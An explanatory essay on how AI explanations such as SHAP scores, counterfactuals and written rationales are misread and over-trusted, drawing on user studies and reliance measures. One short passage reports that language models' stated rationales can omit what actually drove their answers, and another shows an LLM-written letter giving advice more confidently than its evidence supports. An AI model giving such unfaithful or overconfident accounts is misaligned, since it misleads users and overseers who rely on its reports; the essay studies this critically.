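# How AI explanations are misread and over-trusted, and whether testing their compactness and completeness helps

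## What does an AI explanation show, and what does it leave out?

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or have a disease. Developers train these models on past cases instead of writing the rules by hand, and the resulting model often has so many interacting parts that nobody, including the developers, can follow how it gets from a person's details to a score. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make these models understandable. Its audience includes engineers looking for faults, doctors and loan officers deciding whether to follow a score, and the people the score affects.

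The field has no agreed definition of an explanation. A workable one comes from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanation methods. It defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Reasoning means how the model got from one input to one output, functioning means its internal workings, and behaviour means the pattern of outputs an outsider would observe. An explanation needs to present only one aspect to meet this definition, so it can omit nearly everything else about the model.

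An explanation can be local, covering one output such as a refused loan, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after developers have built the model.

### Five explanations of one refusal

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified case that can illustrate all the main kinds of explanation. A 32-year-old woman earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. She applies for a loan. The bank's model uses her age, income and balance, and the bank turns her down.

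Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known method is SHAP. For this applicant it might produce −0.20 for her balance, −0.05 for her income and +0.02 for her age (the figures are invented). She can see that her balance counted most against her, but not what balance would have been enough. She cannot safely infer even that a higher balance would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such questions, including what an applicant should change. The theorem covers any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. It shows that these methods can fail, but for some models the obvious reading will be correct. The applicant cannot tell from the numbers alone whether her model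 is one of them.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example, the bank tells the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000, which is far more useful to someone who wants the loan. But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that an applicant can get helpful advice this way without learning that the model also treated other features as crucial marks against her.

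A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one and shown in its place. The bank could fit a small decision tree to its model's past outputs and find, for example, that the model refuses most applicants who have under $10,000 in the account and earn under $60,000. The tree gives her a rough picture of who is turned away, but it doesn't show how the real model reaches its refusals, because it copies the outputs and can produce them in a different way.

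The bank could instead replace the complex model with a short points table for scoring applicants. The table is then both the model and its explanation, and she can see everything that went into her refusal. But she does not learn how well the table identifies people who fail to repay. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking why the system denied her credit and asking why she is not credit-worthy. No explanation of the model answers the second question. A table can also be too long to help her, since one with ten thousand lines is readable in principle but useless to someone who has only an afternoon to read it.

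The last kind is the written rationale, an explanation in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter to a different refused applicant, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values. The applicant reads that a 48-month loan is much longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, that a low checking balance also counted, and that asking for a much shorter loan would be the most effective step next time. The letter gives the correct values, signs, order of importance and predicted probability, so it passes every faithfulness check the researchers ran. None of those checks covers the advice, which is a claim about what change would help. Attribution scores do not establish such claims, but the advice is worded as confidently as the rest of the letter.

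Language models also write rationales for their own answers. These can read well but omit whatever drove the answer. Even so, about 22% of 1,000 recent papers based a method or a safety argument on them, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why every explanation selects

Most of these omissions are deliberate. A credit model can use a very large number of features, and a letter suggesting a change to each would overwhelm the applicant. Lawmakers and courts have reached the same view. US lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, and the consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, considers more than four "not likely to be helpful" in its official interpretation of that rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian phone customer with a bad automated credit score. According to its press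 release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Selective explanations also suit lenders, because they keep the model secret and make it harder to game.

Lenders have more freedom than it may seem in choosing which reasons to give for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues describe two methods that US guidance has suggested for finding the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal, and neither shows the applicant how far she was from approval. The lender may even give "length of residence" as a reason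 without saying whether hers was too short. Barocas and colleagues think partial disclosure puts the applicant at the lender's mercy, because at best the lender decides what is good for her to know, and at worst it serves its own interests.

### Four qualities that come apart

Calling an explanation "good" therefore runs several things together. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties. Four of them matter most for misreading and over-trust.

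Correctness, also called faithfulness or soundness, is how truthfully the explanation describes the model. An explanation can be correct even when the model it describes is bad. Completeness is how much of the model's reasoning or output the explanation accounts for, and researchers have several formulas for it. Compactness is how small and free of redundancy the explanation is. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as giving only necessary information without overwhelming the reader, and notes that it can conflict with completeness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is correct.

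An explanation can be correct but badly incomplete for its purpose. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the medical example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered to the model. The map correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map contains nothing on risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

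The more plausible of two explanations can be the less accurate one. Suppose the bank trained its model on faulty records and the model learned to treat a larger balance as a bad sign. A correct explanation would seem absurd to any loan officer, while a false one citing a *low* balance as the problem would seem reasonable, so someone judging by plausibility would choose the false one.

### How often anyone checks

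Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020, and found that researchers commonly judged explanations by appearance. One in three papers evaluated the method solely by showing chosen examples that looked reasonable, which tests only plausibility. About one in five ran a study with users, and under a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field of application. More than half of the papers used some quantitative measure, but usually for only one or two of the twelve properties.

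Newer counts show no increase in testing with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. A language model classified the papers, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 25 spot checks. The drop from 22% in the earlier review to 11% is weak evidence of decline, since the two reviews covered different conferences and used different inclusion rules. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who run user studies more often, mostly publish elsewhere.

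*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 explainable AI papers it found, only 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. This is a minimum, because the researchers read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and counted all the others as untested. For machine-learning conferences, 11% is the better figure, though it is still low.

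Measures of explanation quality that don't require human participants are more common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky et al., 2026) sorted those in 362 publications into 41 groups. Yet when Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use explanations at work, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

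### Seven ways to go wrong

Martens and colleagues list seven root causes of harm from explanations that nobody has checked, and illustrate each with a credit decision.

| Cause | Credit example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. |
| Irrelevant | It lists every available feature, though most had no effect on this decision. |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP on the same case, with different random seeds, produce different "important" features. |
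| Incoherent | A lay applicant gets a SHAP explanation as the reason for refusal. |
| Revealing | "If your income were higher than $3,000" gives away a threshold inside the bank's model. |
| Unnecessary | The applicant gets the top 100 features, when $200 more income would have secured the loan. |
| Cherry-picked | The bank asks for more income, ten more years in the job and a loan $100,000 smaller. It withholds that a man with the same record would have got the loan. |

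These are illustrations from people with long experience in the field, who call for research on how often each cause occurs and how severe it is. The list is still useful for showing what can go wrong, partly because the items conflict. Two are about too much information and one is about too little. The bank would consider the "revealing" sentence a leak, but it is exactly what the applicant needs. A test of correctness would catch the first cause and perhaps the third, but it would pass the cherry-picked letter because every statement in it is true.

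### Misreading and over-reliance are separate failures

Martens and colleagues trace several harms to these causes. The first is wrong decisions, and others include privacy breaches and manipulation. People make wrong decisions through misinterpretation, which is drawing a conclusion about the model that the explanation does not support, or through over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

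In Günther and colleagues' example, the applicant whom the bank told to raise her balance to $14,000 plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34 with the extra $10,000. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as exactly $14,000, and that a higher income and two more years of age will not undo the result. The counterfactual supports neither assumption. With some common types of model, they can both be false, in which case the bank refuses her again after she has done all it asked. The explanation was correct and the original refusal may have been sound, so she has misread the model without accepting any wrong output from it.

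In one example from Martens and colleagues, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending. Its explanation lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features, and the judge throws out a plea agreement because of that list. The judge has mistaken the features' importance to the prediction for evidence of danger. This is a different error from deferring too much to the model's prediction, since the judge acts against it.

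A loan officer can over-rely on an explanation without misreading it. Suppose the officer handling the first applicant's file reads the SHAP values, understands that the balance counted most, and believes nothing false about the model. The applicant has $60,000 at another bank, which is not among the model's inputs, and she would have repaid the loan without difficulty. The officer signs the refusal because "low balance" sounds like a good enough reason.

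Real cases will often combine the two mistakes. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, although the model does not. The doctor has both accepted bad advice and misunderstood the model. The difference matters for measuring the harm. A quiz about how the model works would detect the applicant's mistake but not the loan officer's, and a count of the wrong outputs people accepted would do the reverse.

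## Why do people misread accurate explanations?

The loan applicant who planned to reapply at 34 had received a correct counterfactual. She went wrong by assuming several reasonable things that it did not cover, such as that a higher income could only help. Most misreadings of accurate explanations happen this way. The reader needs to know slightly more than the explanation shows, fills the gap with a plausible guess, and doesn't notice doing so.

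*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicated information, which an explanation conveys, from unspecified information, which it does not convey, though readers may think it does. For the applicant, "a balance of $14,000 would have changed the result" is explicated, and "a balance of $20,000 would also have changed the result" is unspecified.

### Four common misreadings

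People sometimes treat a fact about a single case as a rule for the whole model. The applicant's age added 0.02 to her score. If she tells her 60-year-old father that this bank favours older people, she is claiming more than her explanation showed, because in a model with interacting features age can help one person and hurt another. People also make the opposite mistake and apply a fact about the whole model to a single case. Suppose the bank publishes a chart showing that balance is the most important feature across all its customers. A man with $80,000 in his account may then blame his balance, when in fact his income lowered his score.

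Readers of a counterfactual often take it as a ranking of importance. The bank mentioned only the applicant's balance, so she concludes that it mattered most. But the method looks for a small change that would reverse the decision, and there may be several. An income of $70,000 might also have reversed it. Some methods suggest only changes that a person can make, so age might never appear in a counterfactual, however much it affects the model's decision.

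People also easily mistake a model's associations for causes in the world. People with larger balances may repay more often because they have steadier jobs. If the applicant borrows $10,000 from her sister and pays it into her account, her score may improve, but she is no more likely to repay the bank and now has a second debt. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of which explanations ordinary users prefer, one participant who wanted to improve her health thought a list of important features would let her "target the biggest factors". Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested for this mistake in two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, counterfactual explanations made lay people more likely to see the features a model used as causes in the real world, although the explanations gave them no grounds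 to do so.

Readers may also assume that a feature does not matter if the explanation leaves it out. The applicant's letter does not mention her age, so she assumes the bank ignored it, although the model uses it. Her inference would be sensible in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the listener needs, and a friend who explained the refusal but left out an important reason would be misleading her. But a counterfactual method outputs only a change that would reverse the decision, and omits everything else whether or not it matters.

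### Testing what readers think they have learned

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of these, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that uses measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease.

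About half of them dealt with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the measurements. The others dealt with a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Both models are simple enough to read directly. The researchers chose them so that every explanation would be perfectly correct and no misunderstanding could come from a faulty one.

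Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and a different patient.

| Explanation | What participants saw | A statement they could not judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. |
| Decision surface | A map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors for this patient. |
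| Counterfactual | A sentence giving the smallest change to two measurements that would reverse one patient's prediction | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors for this patient. |
| Model architecture | The whole tree, or the whole equation with a table of its weights | Blood pressure has the most impact on this patient's prediction. |

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about explicated information, such as whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would by itself change the prediction from low risk to high. The right answer to this statement was always "true" or "false". The other was about unspecified information, like the statements in the table, and the right answer was always "cannot infer".

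| Explanation | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates, worked out from the 39% and the coefficients of the researchers' regression, and could be off by a few points. (The same calculation reproduces the published figures for explicated information.)

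Someone guessing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. On questions the explanation left open, participants seem to have done worse than that with three of the four explanation types, and only slightly better with counterfactuals. Most of them gave a definite answer when they should have said that the explanation didn't provide one.

Participants were only slightly less confident about unspecified information than about explicated information, averaging 67 and 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though they did much worse on it. With explicated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly, for every type of explanation. With unspecified information, those who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance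 and model architecture but not for the other two types. The answer options may partly explain it, since anyone who picks "cannot infer" is likely to feel less sure than someone who picks "true".

### Do people misread easy explanations more?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the most misleading, and there is some support for this. Participants rated decision surfaces and feature importance as the easiest to understand, but with both they did significantly worse on information the explanation left unspecified than they did with counterfactuals.

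The results for model architecture explanations do not fit the claim that people misread easy explanations more. Participants rated these explanations by far the hardest, more than two points below decision surfaces on a seven-point scale, and scored lowest on their explicated information. If difficulty made people cautious, they should have been most cautious here. Instead they did significantly worse than with counterfactuals, and the main regression found no significant difference between model architecture and either of the easy types. The study is therefore evidence that people misread counterfactuals less, and weaker evidence that they misread easy explanations more. With only four types to compare, counterfactuals could differ for some reason unrelated to difficulty.

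The answer options may also inflate the scores of hard explanations. Someone who doesn't understand an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for that reason alone, and get credit for recognising the explanation's limits. The researchers found that people with low confidence chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often (1.95 times in eight questions, against an average of 1.88). But this comparison between people does not show whether the same person chose it more often for a confusing explanation than for a clear one.

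Those averages also show that the typical participant chose the option only about twice, although it was the right answer to four of the eight questions. People taking a quiz tend to assume that the questions have answers, so some of the low scores may reflect that assumption rather than a settled belief about the model.

The questions also differed in difficulty. For a decision surface, participants could look up a point on a map. One of the counterfactual questions required them to work out, from the word "smallest", that a smaller change would not have been enough. The statement about feature importance matches what many people already know, that a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, so participants may have answered from general knowledge. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions varied but think the effect was negligible.

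In a more reliable comparison from the same experiment, participants who did well on explicated information did not do significantly better or worse on unspecified information. Understanding what an explanation shows did not protect them from misreading what it leaves out. A bank that tests its refusal letters by asking customers to repeat the main reason could get excellent results and still mislead most customers. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding a second explanation that covers what the first omits, but they did not test this.

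### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists found a similar overconfidence long before explainable AI became a field. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, recounts their method. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

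Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes from earlier research. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They assume that knowing the parts of a system means knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea what a complete understanding would look like, and they rarely practise giving explanations. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another possible cause, which is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and may feel that the question has been answered once the speaker plays music.

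Feature attributions seem well suited to producing the illusion because they reduce a complicated model to one number per feature. The loan applicant who knows that her balance contributed −0.20 has learned something true, but the number doesn't show how balance interacts with income and age inside the model.

Chromik and colleagues tested this by having participants play private lenders on a fictional lending website. A model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table, where red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. The strength of the colour depended on the SHAP value. Participants could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

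After exploring, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, described in writing how the model behaves, and answered eight questions that required predicting its outputs. They then saw their results and rated their understanding again. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did it alone online. Only the group that worked alone began by studying the predictions without explanations.

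| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average. Guessing would have produced 1.86, and the moderated group averaged 2.85. Writing an account of the model made the moderated participants doubt themselves. The online participants, who spent much less time on every step, stayed about as confident as before until they saw their scores.

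The last drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have just seen a poor test result will rate themselves lower. Everyone who took the test had also seen explanations, so the study can't show whether SHAP made people better or worse at predicting the model. It does show that people felt they had gained a fair understanding of the model when they could predict it only slightly better than chance.

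Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how they reached their conclusions. They understood the explanations of individual loans but struggled to judge how typical those loans were. Some built rules from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. Others assumed that a feature always pushes the prediction in one direction. When they found a counterexample, they kept this assumption and decided that the AI was illogical.

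*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found a similar mismatch when people were asked about changing an outcome. In its preliminary results, explanations made participants feel better able to get a different decision from the algorithm, but in a test they did about as well as people who had seen no explanation. The paper argues that this is because feature-relevance explanations name the features that matter but not the values that would be enough to change the decision. This is close to what we would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

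These experiments all used charts, tables or short statements about small models, but more recent writing applies the illusion to chatbots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people who ask a language model for advice get a neat chain of reasons in a confident tone, feel that the problem is now clear, and so see less need to check elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as outside information becomes easier to get, because people may believe they already know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about. Both arguments plausibly extend the older findings, but neither paper reports new experiments.

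### Does expertise help?

Expertise helps somewhat. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more often satisfied that they understood when they did not. Among Xuan and colleagues' participants, more educated people were slightly better at recognising unspecified information. A technical background helped people understand what an explanation showed but did not significantly help them see its limits. That study is a poor test of expertise, though, because only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning.

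In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five had a more complex model with SHAP explanations. The researchers had prepared six common problems for them to find, mostly faults planted in the data. For one, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, as a careless analyst might do when filling in missing values, which produced a suspicious spike at 38 in the plots.

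Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the eleven questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was accurate, since the model did favour 38-year-olds, but the participant mistook a fault in the data for a fact about people's incomes. Another ran extra tests on age, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. Participants nonetheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Everyone had one of the two tools, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have found more problems without one.

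Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models and giving everyone access to a tutorial. They asked what the score axis on each kind of plot meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. For plots covering the whole model, 1.9% described it accurately. Around half the participants did not understand the plots at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions.

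People misread accurate explanations partly because of how the tools draw their plots. In the first part of the study, many participants did not notice that the scale changed between plots, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports the same complaint from SHAP users, and adds that SHAP draws long bars even when every feature has contributed very little. A reader can then think a feature was decisive even though the number beside it is correct and tiny. Some readers do question such plots. When *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under EU data-protection law, some found the SHAP plots too difficult and two thought they might be "cognitively misleading".

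Kaur and colleagues also gave about half the survey participants false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This separately tests whether people notice that an explanation is wrong. They did to some extent, since they were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they found the false explanations about as reasonable as the real ones and were just as willing to use the model. About two-thirds of all survey participants thought the model was ready for use.

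People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These analyses were exploratory, and the link between experience and doubts about the model was weak. But one participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a false explanation. Another, with only two months' experience, worried that the spike for people in their late thirties described one particular group, who would soon be older.

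## What is over-reliance, and how could an explanation cause it?

The loan officer over-relied on the model by signing a mistaken refusal because "low balance" sounded like a good enough reason. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
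| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A single decision can count as appropriate by luck. An officer who tosses a coin over every file will reject half of the model's bad advice, along with half of its good advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, includes this definition and the measures that go with it.

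### Comparing the first answer with the last

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, but this can include mistakes the person would have made without the AI. If the officer had decided to refuse the applicant before opening the model's score, the advice did not affect the decision.

Many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for experiments of this sort:

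- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose an officer decides 100 applications with help from a model that gets 80 of them right. Among those 80, her first answer is wrong 20 times, and she switches to the right answer in 15 of those cases. Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Among the 20 applications the model gets wrong, her first answer is right 10 times, but she keeps it only 4 times. Her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.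 To score high on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

The ratios leave out the 10 applications that she and the model both got wrong from the start. The simple measure includes them, so it counts her as accepting 16 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 80%. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, she gave up 6 of the 10 right answers that the model contradicted, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis list another formula, which divides the right answers she gave up by all the cases where she first disagreed with the model, giving 6/30, or 20%. Over-reliance rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies calculated them in the same way.

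Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real jobs nobody records a decision before seeing the AI's advice. People may also stick to a first answer because they gave it. And when a task has many possible answers, a person can swap one wrong answer for another from the AI, and neither ratio includes such cases.

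### What the usual measures hide

Three more loan officers each handle 100 applications with the same model, which is again right on 80 and wrong on 20. Afterwards they rate their trust in the model from 1 to 5.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| Ben | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
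| Carla | 79 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 96% | 82% | 3 |

Ana and Ben agree with the model equally often, but Ana catches all its mistakes and Ben catches half. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary at the same rate of agreement. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its advice, the person's accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%.

Carla's decisions are slightly more accurate than Ben's overall, even though she accepts 85% of the wrong advice and he accepts 50%. Her accuracy is higher because she rarely rejects right advice, which is four times as common as wrong advice. If an explanation made Ben behave like Carla, his accuracy would rise slightly, but he would catch fewer of the model's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case, in which explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four points, but not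 by helping people tell right advice from wrong.

Carla trusts the model least but over-relies on it most, perhaps because she has a pile of files to finish by five o'clock. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can lead people to rely on a model more or less than they trust it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation.

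Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported a rate of over-reliance, and 8 reported a rate of under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty also used questionnaires, and 20 recruited novices. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement in the field as a whole is probably worse.

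### An explanation as a sign of competence

The simplest account of how explanations cause over-reliance is that people take the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content, as evidence that the system is reliable. For example, a bank might write "we refused your application because our system assessed it as unsuitable", which is worded like an explanation but gives no reason for the refusal.

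Eiband and colleagues tested explanations like this, which they called placebic. *Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, reports that these empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. This is evidence about trust, and Carla's case shows why it may not carry over to decisions.

More detail may have a similar effect. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, describe a study in which 32 people read short or detailed accounts of the data behind an AI system. The detailed accounts made people trust the system more and feel they understood it better. Anik and Bunt suggest that this could lead to over-reliance, but their participants made no consequential decisions.

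### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives another account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what a right answer is worth to them. Accepting the AI's advice takes no effort, so if reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the advice. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

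They tested this in five online maze studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who noticed this could tell that the suggestion was wrong.

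| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Suggestion alone or with a highlighted path, in small, medium and large mazes | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, with no clear difference in the others. |
| 2 (170 new people) | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Over-reliance was higher with written directions, in medium and large mazes. |
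| 3 (31 new people) | Paths that stopped at the wall, or turned blue after crossing it | Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion. |
| 4 (114 people) | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. |
| 5 (76 people) | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for highlighted paths than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones. |

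These results fit the account well, with one exception. The researchers had predicted that highlighted paths would also help in medium mazes. When the paths didn't help, the researchers suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. This sort of reasoning is risky because it can explain any disappointing result, since one can always say afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret several earlier failures this way. Their fifth study partly addresses this problem, because it measures how much people value an explanation separately from how often they over-rely.

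The result with the blue path is striking, but it comes from only 15 people. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because a highlighted path is a complete argument for the answer and one visible flaw is enough to refute it. The officer looking at SHAP values can't check the answer this way, since no bar in the chart shows that the applicant would in fact have repaid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

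### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people given explanations rarely analyse each AI recommendation, but form a general rule about whether to follow the AI and apply that. They tested a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which interrupt a doctor's quick judgement.

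Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended swaps and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar the flavours were. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

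Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Another group had no AI. The results below, from 199 people, are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
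|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy was almost the same and the difference in trust was not statistically significant. A study that measured only accuracy and trust would have missed the drop in over-reliance. People in the forcing designs became more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they were correct roughly 67% of the time, against 72% without forcing.

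Even with forcing, people did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI at all. The experiment can't show whether the explanations or the advice alone caused this, because no group received advice without an explanation. On the whole task, which counted both the ingredient removed and its replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26% with forcing, which was not significant.

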